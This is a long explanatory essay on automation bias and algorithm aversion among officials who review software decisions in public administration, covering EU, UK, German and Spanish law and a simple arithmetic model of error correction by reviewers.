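# Automation bias, algorithm aversion and the boundary between human and machine decisions in public administration

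## What the boundary is and how it can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, ignoring contrary evidence or not looking for it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's output more often than its accuracy warrants, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Both matter to government because public bodies use software to score, rank or decide benefit claims, child-protection referrals, police patrols, job placements and tax returns, and the law often requires a human to make the final decision. The boundary is the rule that sets which decisions, or which steps of a decision, a human must take. In a review, a human examines the machine's output and has the power to change the result.

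### One claim under four arrangements

Suppose a tenant applies for housing benefit after losing her job. The agency's software counts a one-off redundancy payment in her tax record as regular wages and puts her income above the limit, although she is entitled to the benefit. This is an ordinary sort of mistake, and an agency could handle the claim in four ways that give a human quite different chances of correcting it.

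Under full automation, the software refuses the claim and sends the letter without an official opening the file. Humans shaped the decision earlier, when they turned the income rule into code. The tenant can get a human to consider the case only outside the process, by going to a court or tribunal.

Under decision support, the software recommends refusal and a caseworker (an official who decides individual cases) sees the recommendation next to the file. She formally decides, and she can change any result before it takes effect. No arrangement gives a human more formal control, but in practice the tenant's money depends on whether the caseworker opens the employer's letter that explains the payment.

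The agency might instead use software to score every claim for risk of error or fraud, and have an investigator look into the claims that score high. The tenant's uneven earnings raise her score. The investigator can clear her, but by then she has waited weeks for her rent money. He can do nothing about a claim that the software scored too low, because he never sees it.

With review on request, the software refuses the claim and the tenant receives a letter offering a review by a human. The reviewer can change the result, but only after it has taken effect and only if the tenant asks. Tenants who assume the computer calculated correctly will not ask for a review.

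Drawing the boundary means choosing among these arrangements and choosing which decisions go into each. Policing it means making sure that a human really makes the decisions reserved for one. The two tasks need different skills and fail in different ways. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* treats the degree of automation as a design choice with social and ethical implications, and repeats the usual engineering advice to fully automate tasks that need no flexibility and carry a low risk of system failure. Comparing an income with a limit seems to fit that description, unless the income includes a redundancy payment. Judging whether the tenant had good reason to leave an earlier job clearly does not, because the law gives officials discretion, meaning room to choose between lawful outcomes.

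An agency can draw the boundary sensibly and still enforce it badly. A caseworker may sign a decision that the law treats as human even though the software has settled the matter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see the greatest danger where institutions rely on a human decision but a machine steers it. Human review then exists on paper but seldom corrects the result when the machine is wrong. An agency can also enforce a badly drawn boundary well, but even a diligent, closely supervised investigator cannot rescue claims that are never sent to him. *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023) argues that the law covered fully automated decisions and neglected those in which a human took part at any stage, although officials who make many similar decisions in a row are especially likely to defer to a recommendation.

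### Automation bias and its neighbours

The idea of automation bias came out of aviation and healthcare. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition names two errors. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software misses a disability supplement that the tenant is due, and the caseworker, seeing no prompt, does not check for it. In a commission error, a person acts on the machine's wrong output. For example, the caseworker signs the refusal even though the employer's letter is in the file.

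Drawing on the psychological literature, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, attribute automation bias to a belief that automated systems are superior and a reluctance to do demanding mental work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for its size.

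Complacency is closely related to automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists what its definitions have in common: a human monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some norm requires, and failures follow. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A caseworker with sixty files who stops opening attachments is complacent. If her colleague reads the employer's letter but still believes the software over it, he shows automation bias without complacency.

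Researchers disagree on where to draw the line between automation bias and complacency. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, use "automation bias" for errors people make when the automation gives wrong advice and "complacency" for errors they make when it fails to give advice. Under this definition, what Mosier and colleagues called an omission error no longer counts as automation bias. The wider usage, which counts both errors as automation bias, suits public administration better, because an agency needs to know about both, whatever their psychological causes, and the same caseworker using decision support can make both.

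Anchoring is the pull of a starting figure on later estimates. If the software proposes €300 a month and the caseworker, after thinking it over, awards €320 where she would have awarded €400 without the proposal, the €300 has anchored her. A figure pencilled in by a colleague could have had the same effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies both effects among users of pathology software, reports a stricter test for automation bias, which counts the cases in which a person first reached the right judgement alone and then gave it up for the machine's wrong one. The test needs a record of that first judgement, which an agency does not collect if it shows the recommendation together with the file.

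Justified trust is the hardest to tell apart from bias, because both look like agreement to an observer. A caseworker who accepts nearly every recommendation from software that is nearly always right may be behaving sensibly. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and point out that a person may have to rely on a system they distrust. Neither trust nor reliance shows whether the person can tell good advice from bad. In the literature Raees and Papangelis review, over-reliance means accepting wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

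### Aversion and selective adherence

The guidance *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) describes both over-reliance and what it calls automation distrust bias, in which people disregard a system's useful contributions because they are sceptical of the technology in general or overrate prudence, common sense and human expertise. This is algorithm aversion, and it can occur without any dislike of computers. For example, a caseworker who once saw the software miscount a redundancy payment and now ignores its income figures for everyone is averse if those figures are usually more accurate than her own.

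Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's stereotypes or prior judgement and setting it aside when it does not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc derived the idea from research on how officials read evidence, which found that people give more weight to information that agrees with what they already believe. For example, software might recommend refusing two tenants with identical files, and a caseworker might sign the refusal for the one with a foreign surname but check the employer's letter for the other. Neither decision would stand out on its own, since the first could be automation bias and the second careful review. Her overall rate of overrides (decisions that depart from the machine's output) may also look normal. Detecting the pattern requires comparing her decisions across groups of tenants for whom the software gave the same advice.

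Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also proposed, as a hypothesis to test, that machines could make discrimination worse. A score seems neutral, so a person inclined to think badly of a group can treat it as permission to act on that view. If caseworkers do behave this way, human review offers least protection to the people whom a biased system is most likely to harm, because the machine's error matches what the caseworker already expects.

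### Three yardsticks for "too much"

Researchers have used three different standards to judge whether someone relies too much on a machine.

One way to measure automation bias is to compare people who have an aid with people who have none. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment with software that alerts prescribers to drug errors, including a control condition without the software. Correct support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without the software. This comparison suits an agency deciding whether to buy a tool. It doesn't show whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a person's, because the control condition included no advice.

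Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore argue for comparing an algorithm's advice with the same advice from a human. If people follow a score of 4 out of 10 just as readily when it comes from a consultant, the effect applies to expert numbers in general. The two researchers also require that participants see evidence against the advice, since following it may otherwise be reasonable. They designed their experiment on teachers' contracts to meet both conditions. However, people who follow bad advice from consultants and software equally often show no automation bias by this test, even though claimants still lose money as a result.

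The remaining comparison is with the machine's actual accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give it a precise form. They define a person's reliance level as

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}],$$

where $a$ is the final decision, $y^{AI}$ the machine's recommendation and $y^{H}$ the person's own judgement before seeing it. Only disagreements count, because a person who already agreed with the machine reveals nothing by going along with it. Next they work out how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would follow the machine. Anyone who follows it more often than that over-relies, and anyone who follows it less often under-relies.

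The definition of Guo and colleagues can contradict the ordinary way of counting errors. Suppose that a caseworker and the software disagree on 100 claims, that the software is right on 70 of them, and that nothing in the files shows which 70. She would do best to follow it every time and get 70 right. Instead she follows it on 80, picked more or less at random, and gets 62 right. She accepts 56 correct recommendations and 24 wrong ones, and rejects 14 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones. Her main fault by the ordinary count is over-reliance, because she accepts more wrong recommendations than she rejects correct ones. But she under-relies by the definition of Guo and colleagues, and a manager who told her to be more sceptical would make her results worse.

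The files may hold the answer, if she reads them. The ideal is then to follow the software on exactly the right 70 claims, but she could follow it on 70 and still choose the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues call the resulting harm discrimination loss (in the sense of telling cases apart) and distinguish it from reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom. The remedies differ because someone who misjudges the machine's accuracy may need to know its track record, while someone who doesn't use the files may need more incentive to read them.

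All of this assumes that somebody can know the right answer, as they can with the tenant's income. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is true of many of the decisions humans are supposed to oversee. In their example, a supplier of hiring software promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The software selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%, which breaks that promise. The employer's reviewer may still judge the process fair, and discrimination law doesn't hold either of them to the supplier's threshold. Where officials have discretion, the machine's "accuracy" is often just its agreement with past officials, which is a weaker standard than being correct.

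An old experiment shows that an aid can improve performance on one measure and worsen it on another. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students use a simple flight simulator and gave half of them an aid that announced events and told them what to do. She warned them that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Yet they gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68, because the aid helped so much on the 88 events where it worked.

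Whether the students were biased depends on the comparison. Compared with working without the aid, they did worse on the twelve events where it failed but better on the job as a whole. Given the aid's accuracy, they clearly relied on it too much, because they followed it about two times in three when it contradicted the instruments, and the instruments were always right in those cases. We can't tell whether they relied on the aid more than they would have on a person, since no student received the same directives from one. When Skitka asked how reliable the aid was, the students guessed about 82%. The true figure was 94%, so they would have counted as sceptics on a questionnaire about trust.

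Students with joysticks work in very different conditions from officials in a benefits office, and this kind of gap is common in the research. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis selected, 20 used novices. But the dispute about measurement applies equally to officials. Two researchers can observe the same behaviour and publish opposite conclusions, without either making a mistake, if one compares it with how people respond to human advice and the other with how they act without advice.

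### Why errors in both directions matter

When a caseworker relies too heavily on the software, human review no longer corrects its errors. The agency pays for a caseworker and the tenant believes that a person considered her case, but the wrong refusal still goes out, and the human signature makes it harder to challenge. The harm from aversion is easier to overlook, because a human who overrules a computer looks like a safeguard. If the software was right, the override has taken money from someone entitled to it or given it to someone who was not.

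The European Union's AI Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this could reflect a deliberate preference for tolerating some human error as long as the power to decide does not shift to machines. They also warn that suppliers may respond by designing systems that nudge reviewers to overcorrect, which would harm the agency and the people whose cases it decides. The preference is defensible where a decision calls for judgement about a person's circumstances, but much harder to defend where a suspicious caseworker cuts a tenant's correctly calculated award.

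An agency also cannot cure one error just by pushing staff towards the other. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its right outputs that she changes for the worse. In the 100 disputed claims above, the caseworker who follows the software in 80 claims chosen at random has a catch rate of 20% (6 of 30) and a false override rate of 20% (14 of 70). If a course about the dangers of automation leads her to follow the software only half the time, but makes her no better at spotting its mistakes, both rates rise to 50% and the number of claims she gets right falls from 62 to 50.

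## How statutes and courts decide whether a human decided

Suppose the tenant challenges the refusal and the agency produces a decision notice with a caseworker's signature. The signature proves that a human took part, but not that she decided anything. European legislators and courts have responded in two ways. Some statutes forbid full automation of certain decisions, usually those that involve discretion. Other rules set a standard for what the human must contribute, which determines what the caseworker would have to do with the tenant's file before the law treated the decision as hers.

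### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them, as a refusal of housing benefit does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. Laux and Ruschemeier list three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it and provides adequate safeguards, or the person has consented. Public bodies mostly rely on legal authorisation, so a parliament that wants software to refuse benefits can authorise this by statute.

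Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. Otherwise, an agency could escape the rule by paying someone to click "confirm". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The tenant's caseworker would have to open the employer's letter and be free to act on it. More recently, the European Data Protection Supervisor described measures that could make human oversight effective, but stated that it was not interpreting the law (EDPS, 2025). Laux and Ruschemeier think the required level of involvement is still unclear, and that an outsider can almost never prove that a human really made a decision.

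The leading ruling on Article 22 is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the credit scores of SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting the view that SCHUFA had only done preparatory work and the bank had made the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rested on the referring German court's factual finding that a score that was too low led to refusal "in almost all cases".

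In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court also reasoned that treating the score as a mere preparatory act would create a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection. The GDPR entitles people to information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand that information only from the bank, which usually can't explain how the credit agency calculated the score.

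Since the SCHUFA ruling, it is too simple to say that Article 22 does not cover decision support. Lawyers had usually read it that way, and *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem*, a research project's web page from FernUniversität in Hagen, describes it that way too. Laux and Ruschemeier take the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even when the responsible official has the formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. On their reading, a caseworker's power to change the result would be no defence if she hardly ever used it.

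However, the "almost all cases" finding is a crude guide to whether anyone reviewed the files. Suppose software recommends refusing 1,000 claims and is wrong about 50. One caseworker finds 30 of the errors (60%) and overrides only those refusals. Another overrides 30 refusals at random and can expect to catch one or two errors. Both follow the software in 97% of cases, so a court that looked only at that figure would treat them alike. An agency could also lower the figure by telling staff to override more often, even if nobody read the files more carefully.

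It is also uncertain how far the ruling applies to public administration. The court based its reasoning on a situation with three parties, in which one company scored the applicant and another made the decision. An agency that runs its own scoring software can explain the score to the tenant, so the argument about missing information is weaker. But the argument about circumvention applies equally, because a caseworker who signs whatever the software recommends has the same effect whether the agency or a supplier owns the software.

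In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may take them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle how much a human has to do for a decision to fall outside the article.

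### The British test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a statutory standard for human involvement in decisions. It replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

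The Act also changes the consequences of finding that no human was meaningfully involved. Organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The test now mainly triggers safeguards rather than banning automation, which gives an agency a reason to claim that its caseworkers' involvement is meaningful. If that claim succeeds when a caseworker signed without reading, the tenant is worse off than she would be under full automation, because she has had no real review and can't use these provisions to demand one.

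To avoid that result, a court would have to look at what the caseworker did. Authority to change the decision seems necessary but can't be enough, since she might never use it. The reference to profiling suggests that a court should also consider how much of the reasoning the software supplied. If the software calculated the tenant's income, applied the limit and drafted the letter, the caseworker had only to check those steps, and it's hard to see how her involvement could be meaningful if she checked none of them.

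### Keeping discretion for officials

German law limits full automation by the kind of decision. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Discretion is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to recover an overpayment. A margin of appreciation is the freedom to judge whether those conditions are met, where the law uses a term that needs evaluation and the courts largely defer to the authority's evaluation.

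Section 35a specifies which decisions need an official, but not how carefully the official must examine them, and it does not apply when software only recommends. The rule is easier to apply than a test of meaningful involvement, because a lawyer can classify a power by reading the statute, without studying how officials work. Its weakness is that an official with discretion over a repayment can accept the software's proposal every time and the agency will still comply with the letter of section 35a.

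Section 24 of the same Act would have helped the tenant more. It requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts a person reports that the automated procedure would miss, such as a redundancy payment that the software mistakes for wages. The German Social Code has its own rule for benefits, which permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, so a person or other software still has to identify that reason.

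Spain's national rule, Article 41 of Law 40/2015, defines automated administrative action as an act that an authority carries out entirely by electronic means, without the direct involvement of a public employee. Before using it, the authority must name the bodies responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining, supervising and, where appropriate, auditing the system, and the body responsible for the decision if someone challenges it. The article doesn't exclude discretionary decisions, and it sets no minimum for the employee's involvement. If an employee intervenes directly, even carelessly, the act falls outside the definition and the authority doesn't have to name these bodies.

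*El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (Ponce Solé, 2025) collects further rules from several Spanish regions. Catalonia allows automation only for acts that an authority can program with objective criteria and parameters, and Aragon excludes cases that call for subjective criteria. Galicia has automated the grant or refusal of subsidies when software can check whether the applicant meets the conditions. Barcelona's port authority allows automation for certificates, for procedural steps that don't decide anything, and for decisions under published criteria that let applicants foresee the outcome before they apply. Valencia, by contrast, promotes automation to cut administrative burdens, especially where there are many similar files.

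### The reserve of humanity

Spanish lawyers call the idea behind such limits a *reserva de humanidad*, or reserve of humanity. It holds that only human officials may exercise certain public powers, though software may assist them. Ponce Solé, an administrative lawyer in Barcelona, draws on the older rule that reserves some public powers for civil servants. Some steps in his argument are stronger than others.

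Ponce Solé begins with the right to good administration. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights lists parts of this right, such as the right to a hearing and the right to reasons. He adds a duty of care, which obliges an authority to weigh every relevant factor, ignore irrelevant ones and look for the decision that best serves the general interest. Spain's Supreme Court has treated good administration as an implicit constitutional principle, so this step of his argument has solid legal support in Spain.

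Ponce Solé concludes that an official with discretion must weigh the particular case with due care, not choose freely between options that are equally acceptable in law. In his view, this rules out leaving the decision to software that applies rules written in advance, because the programmer has fixed the answer before anyone has seen the case. He calls this an unlawful hardening of discretion. He accepts rule-based software as a guide, provided that a human adapts its result to the case.

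Like software, officials follow rules written in advance. Agencies issue detailed guidance so that two tenants with the same problem get the same answer, and courts allow this as long as officials can depart from the guidance. Software might meet the same standard if it applied the guidance and sent every unusual case to an official. Whether it did would depend on how well it identified those cases, which varies between systems.

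Ponce Solé then gives four reasons why machine learning, in which software derives its own patterns from data, cannot exercise discretion either. Machines lack empathy, and good decisions need emotion as well as reasoning. They cannot perform abductive inference, forming a plausible explanation for something puzzling. A person is entitled to have a human consider and answer what she says in her own defence. Finally, an authority must give reasons, and it can't if nobody understands how the system reached its result.

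Ponce Solé's point about abduction has held up least well. He supports it with the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce and with commentary from 2008 and 2018, but a current language model given the tenant's file could easily suggest that one unusually high month was a redundancy payment, though it might be wrong, as a caseworker might. Ponce Solé limits his conclusion to the present state of technology, so a doctrine based on this premise would have to change as the technology did.

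Empathy is a stronger reason for wanting human officials than for assuming that they will behave well. A caseworker with sixty files may feel nothing for any of the claimants, or she may feel more for those who resemble her, which could lead to selective adherence. Ponce Solé acknowledges that software can reduce human bias and unwanted variation between similar cases. His argument therefore depends on officials' empathy improving enough decisions to outweigh these gains, but he offers no measurements to show that it does.

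Courts have given some support to the arguments from hearings and reasons, which do not depend on what machines lack. France's Constitutional Council held in 2018 that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision. In 2022 the EU court held that a directive on airline passenger data, which required predetermined criteria, precluded self-learning systems that change those criteria without human intervention. Ponce Solé also criticises the EU's travel authorisation system for visa-exempt visitors, because its rules provide for reasons and an appeal but no hearing before a refusal.

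These rulings are narrower than a reserve of humanity. In both, the judges objected to systems that change without human control, so a learned model that the authority tests, freezes and can explain might be acceptable. The rights to a hearing and to reasons also apply when an authority has no discretion, so they support good procedure for every claimant rather than reserving discretionary decisions for humans.

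The law on delegation may offer a firmer basis. In suggestions to the Commission quoted by Ponce Solé, the European Ombudsman recalled that EU institutions may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose exercise they can review strictly against objective criteria. They may not delegate wide discretion. If using an AI system counts as delegation, the same limit applies however capable the system is, because the argument depends on who is accountable for policy choices. A court would still have to accept that software can be a delegate, which an agency could dispute by calling the system a tool.

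The reserve is not absolute either. Spain's Digital Rights Charter, which is not binding law, reserves discretionary decisions for people unless legislation allows automated ones with adequate safeguards. Ponce Solé's own draft statute also lets the legislature make exceptions if it justifies them. The draft prescribes a penalty for breaching the reserve but leaves the amount blank.

A more serious problem is that a reserve of humanity excludes only full automation, so a caseworker who adopts the software's proposal without thought still formally satisfies it. Ponce Solé's draft addresses this by requiring substantive supervision by someone who understands the system, can significantly alter the decision and has been trained against automation bias, but only for systems that EU law classes as high-risk and for decisions that may affect constitutional rights. He would also let software assess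 the tenant's income, because applying the limit involves no discretion. But her problem came from how a fact was classified, and a rule about discretion does not protect claimants when the software gets their facts wrong.

### Fettered discretion

English administrative lawyers call Ponce Solé's hardening of discretion "fettering". An official with discretion must use it. She may follow a policy or give great weight to advice, but she must still consider whether a case warrants an exception. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) suggests that an official who unreflectively follows a machine's prompts may breach this rule. It cites *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), in which the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal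 because he had in effect let a colleague decide. A caseworker who refuses every request that the software scores as high-risk is in much the same position.

The tenant couldn't rely on fettering, because nobody has discretion over the size of her income. Kazim and Tomlinson identify other grounds that fit her case better. An authority must take account of relevant considerations. It must also take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts, a duty of inquiry that the House of Lords set out in the 1970s in a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council. A caseworker who relies on the software's income figure without reading the employer's letter in the file has arguably breached that duty. The caseworker may also make an error of fact, for instance by using an output for a decision that the system's designers never meant it to support.

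These grounds set a more concrete standard than "meaningful" involvement. The reviewer must know the facts that matter, consider them and, where she has discretion, be genuinely willing to depart from the recommendation. When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, however, courts had not yet applied any of the grounds to automation bias, so the two lawyers were describing what existing doctrine could support.

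### The AI Act's division of duties

Administrative courts review decisions after someone challenges them, while the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight in advance, for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many that public authorities use in areas such as benefits, education and asylum. The European Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

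The EU AI Act divides oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in this case the benefits agency. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must also enable those people to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias.

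Laux and Ruschemeier show that this division poorly matches the causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface and instructions, while the agency controls the caseworker's workload, training, time per file and the consequences of a mistake. A provider could put a well-designed warning on every screen, and the agency could still set a quota that leaves no time to open attachments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2), read with Article 14, should oblige agencies to enable awareness of the bias to the extent that they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but it does not bind courts.

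Neither article specifies how the caseworker should handle a particular file. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore conclude, in light of the SCHUFA judgment, that a decision may be automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and the agency have both met their duties. They also doubt that SCHUFA's scoring system counts as AI under the AI Act, so a tool may fall outside that Act and still produce automated decisions under the GDPR.

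A system in one of the listed areas is exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider makes that assessment itself before putting the system on the market. One qualifying condition covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on a tool meant only to support a decision, and that it is unclear how anyone could prove the tool had no influence. The duty to enable awareness of automation bias does not apply to exempt systems. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to check the safeguards in Article 14(4)(b) before claiming the exemption.

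None of these duties yet binds a benefits agency. They were due to apply to the listed areas from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, such as public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until December 2027, a benefits claimant has to rely on data protection law and national administrative law.

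### Awareness and overcorrection

Laux and Ruschemeier expect many providers to treat the awareness duty as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the user manual would satisfy. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider can't know whether it is without checking the result. The experiments on remedies, discussed later, address whether awareness training changes behaviour. The Act leaves out measures that could reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, such as a lighter caseload.

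The duty also gives providers an incentive to encourage overcorrection, as Laux and Ruschemeier warn. A provider could, for instance, show compliance by labeling its software's results as uncertain, whether or not the labels track real mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier consider an alternative in which the provider anticipates how reviewers overcorrect or undercorrect and designs the outputs to minimize the expected harm from errors. That would go beyond what Article 14(4)(b) requires.

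They also leave open whether automation bias and algorithm aversion might cancel out. Even if the two balanced in a caseworker's overall rate of agreement with the system, claimants would still have received wrong decisions when the caseworker accepted a wrong recommendation or rejected a correct one.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose putting the detail into the technical standards that accompany the Act. A standard could require providers, and ideally deployers too, to follow current research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases. The most demanding version would test each oversight arrangement for bias before use, which they expect legislators to find too expensive. A cheaper version would be a checklist of causes and remedies verified by psychologists. A requirement to follow current research would keep up with new findings, but it would also leave providers to interpret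 a literature that, as they acknowledge, is uncertain about both the causes of bias and the remedies.

### Proving bias in court

To prove that automation bias caused the refusal, the tenant's lawyer must show that the recommendation changed what the caseworker did. The lawyer can show that the recommendation was wrong and that the caseworker signed the refusal without reading the letter. But one file can't show what she would have done without the recommendation, since she might still have missed the letter, or read it and misunderstood the rule.

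Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a court usually considers one failure, while psychologists establish a bias from many observations, mostly in experiments. Recreating an agency's working conditions in an experiment afterwards would probably cost too much and take too long. A standard test of a caseworker's susceptibility to automation bias might help one day, but they warn that researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

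They regard expert testimony as the most practical route. An expert could examine the instructions that caseworkers received and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. If the caseworker approved the refusal eleven seconds after opening a forty-page file, she can't have read it. That is evidence of inadequate review, though it doesn't show that the software was the reason. The AI Act's rules on documentation and record-keeping would preserve such evidence.

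The expert also needs to know what the right decision was, which is often impossible when an official has discretion. Laux and Ruschemeier add that legal proceedings have no independent standard for the right outcome, because the only way to assess the outcome of one proceeding is to hold another.

Kazim and Tomlinson reach a similar view from practice, but they note that if the caseworker overlooked a relevant fact, the tenant can challenge that omission directly, and the court need not decide why it happened. Claims that depend on the bias itself are much harder. Kazim and Tomlinson give the example of an automated triage system in which every case with a high-risk flag ends in an adverse decision. To decide whether officials relied too heavily on the flag, a court would need data on patterns of decisions, and they warn that litigators can't count on the government to collect this data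 in enough detail or to publish it.

The tenant's lawyer would therefore do better not to mention automation bias. But this works only for errors the claimant can see. A tenant who doesn't know that the software counted her redundancy payment as wages may not realise there is anything to challenge. Article 86 of the AI Act will give people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that harms them, which may uncover some of these cases.

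### The case against the split

Nearly all of these rules depend on classifying decisions as automated or human. Ruschemeier and Hondrich, a lawyer and a psychologist, argue in a 2024 article that this classification is a mistake. The law restricts full automation but regulates decision support lightly, on the assumption that a human ensures fairness and quality. Automation bias undermines that assumption and, in the worst case, makes decisions worse than they would have been without the software.

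Hondrich and Ruschemeier (2023) note in *Bias through Verifiability* that people are poor at passively monitoring a machine and struggle to judge how far to rely on one. The law still holds the human reviewer responsible, so she takes the blame for failures she had little chance of preventing, while the manufacturer and the agency can avoid it. Hondrich and Ruschemeier conclude that partly and fully automated decisions carry comparable risks and that EU law's distinction between them is "not convincing".

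That conclusion depends heavily on what counts as "comparable". If a caseworker catches half of the software's mistakes and rarely spoils a correct result, decision support protects claimants much better than full automation, which is a reason for the law to treat the two differently. If she catches 2%, the two differ mostly in appearance. The psychological evidence shows that the second situation can occur, but not that it always does. It is therefore a strong reason not to assume that human involvement protects claimants, but a weaker reason to reject separate rules for decisions where it demonstrably does.

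Their alternative standard is verifiability, meaning how far a reviewer can check whether the output is correct. It depends on the system (how many steps a check requires), the user (whether she has the confidence and energy to check) and the context (whether she has time). Hondrich and Ruschemeier believe that the weakest of these factors limits overall verifiability. A well-trained caseworker may be one click away from the employer's letter, but if she has forty seconds per file she won't read it. This is plausible, but they offer little support for it. They cite studies in which changing a single factor affected automation bias, which would also happen if strength in one factor could partly make up for weakness in another.

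A verifiability test would give courts something to examine. An agency could document how long a proper check takes, whether the evidence is accessible and how many files each caseworker handles. A court could then judge whether review was possible, without reconstructing the caseworker's thinking, before asking whether it happened. Showing that review was possible would not prove that it happened, but an arrangement that made checking impossible would fail at the first step.

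Hondrich and Ruschemeier mention several legal remedies: different levels of review, assessment of systems before use, rotation of reviewers, new rights for the people affected, restrictions modelled on Article 22, and rules that make it easier to prove a case. The last would probably help the tenant most, because the agency holds the time stamps and override records and could be required to show that somebody opened the letter.

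## What a simple model says about reviewing a machine

Suppose a court orders the agency to release its override records, and they show that caseworkers overturned 3.4% of the software's decisions. We can learn little from that figure about how well they reviewed the files, just as the 97% agreement rate did not distinguish the careful caseworker from the one who overrode at random. Some arithmetic shows what the agency would have to measure instead.

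### Errors removed and errors added

Take yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, and assume that someone can later establish the right answer. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, $c$ the reviewer's catch rate and $f$ her false override rate. With only two possible outcomes, overturning a wrong output always makes it right, and overturning a right one always makes it wrong. The share of decisions still wrong after review is therefore

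$$e(1-c) + f(1-e).$$

The term $e(1-c)$ covers the machine's errors that the reviewer missed, and $f(1-e)$ covers the errors she introduced. Without review the share would simply be $e$, so review helps only if

$$c \cdot e > f \cdot (1-e).$$

Suppose the software decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 of them wrong, so $e$ is 5%. Two reviewers each override it 340 times. Reviewer A overturns 150 wrong outputs and 190 right ones. Her false override rate is only 2%, but it applies to 9,500 right outputs, so she leaves 540 errors, 40 more than if nobody had reviewed anything. Reviewer B overturns 300 wrong outputs and 40 right ones, and leaves 240 errors.

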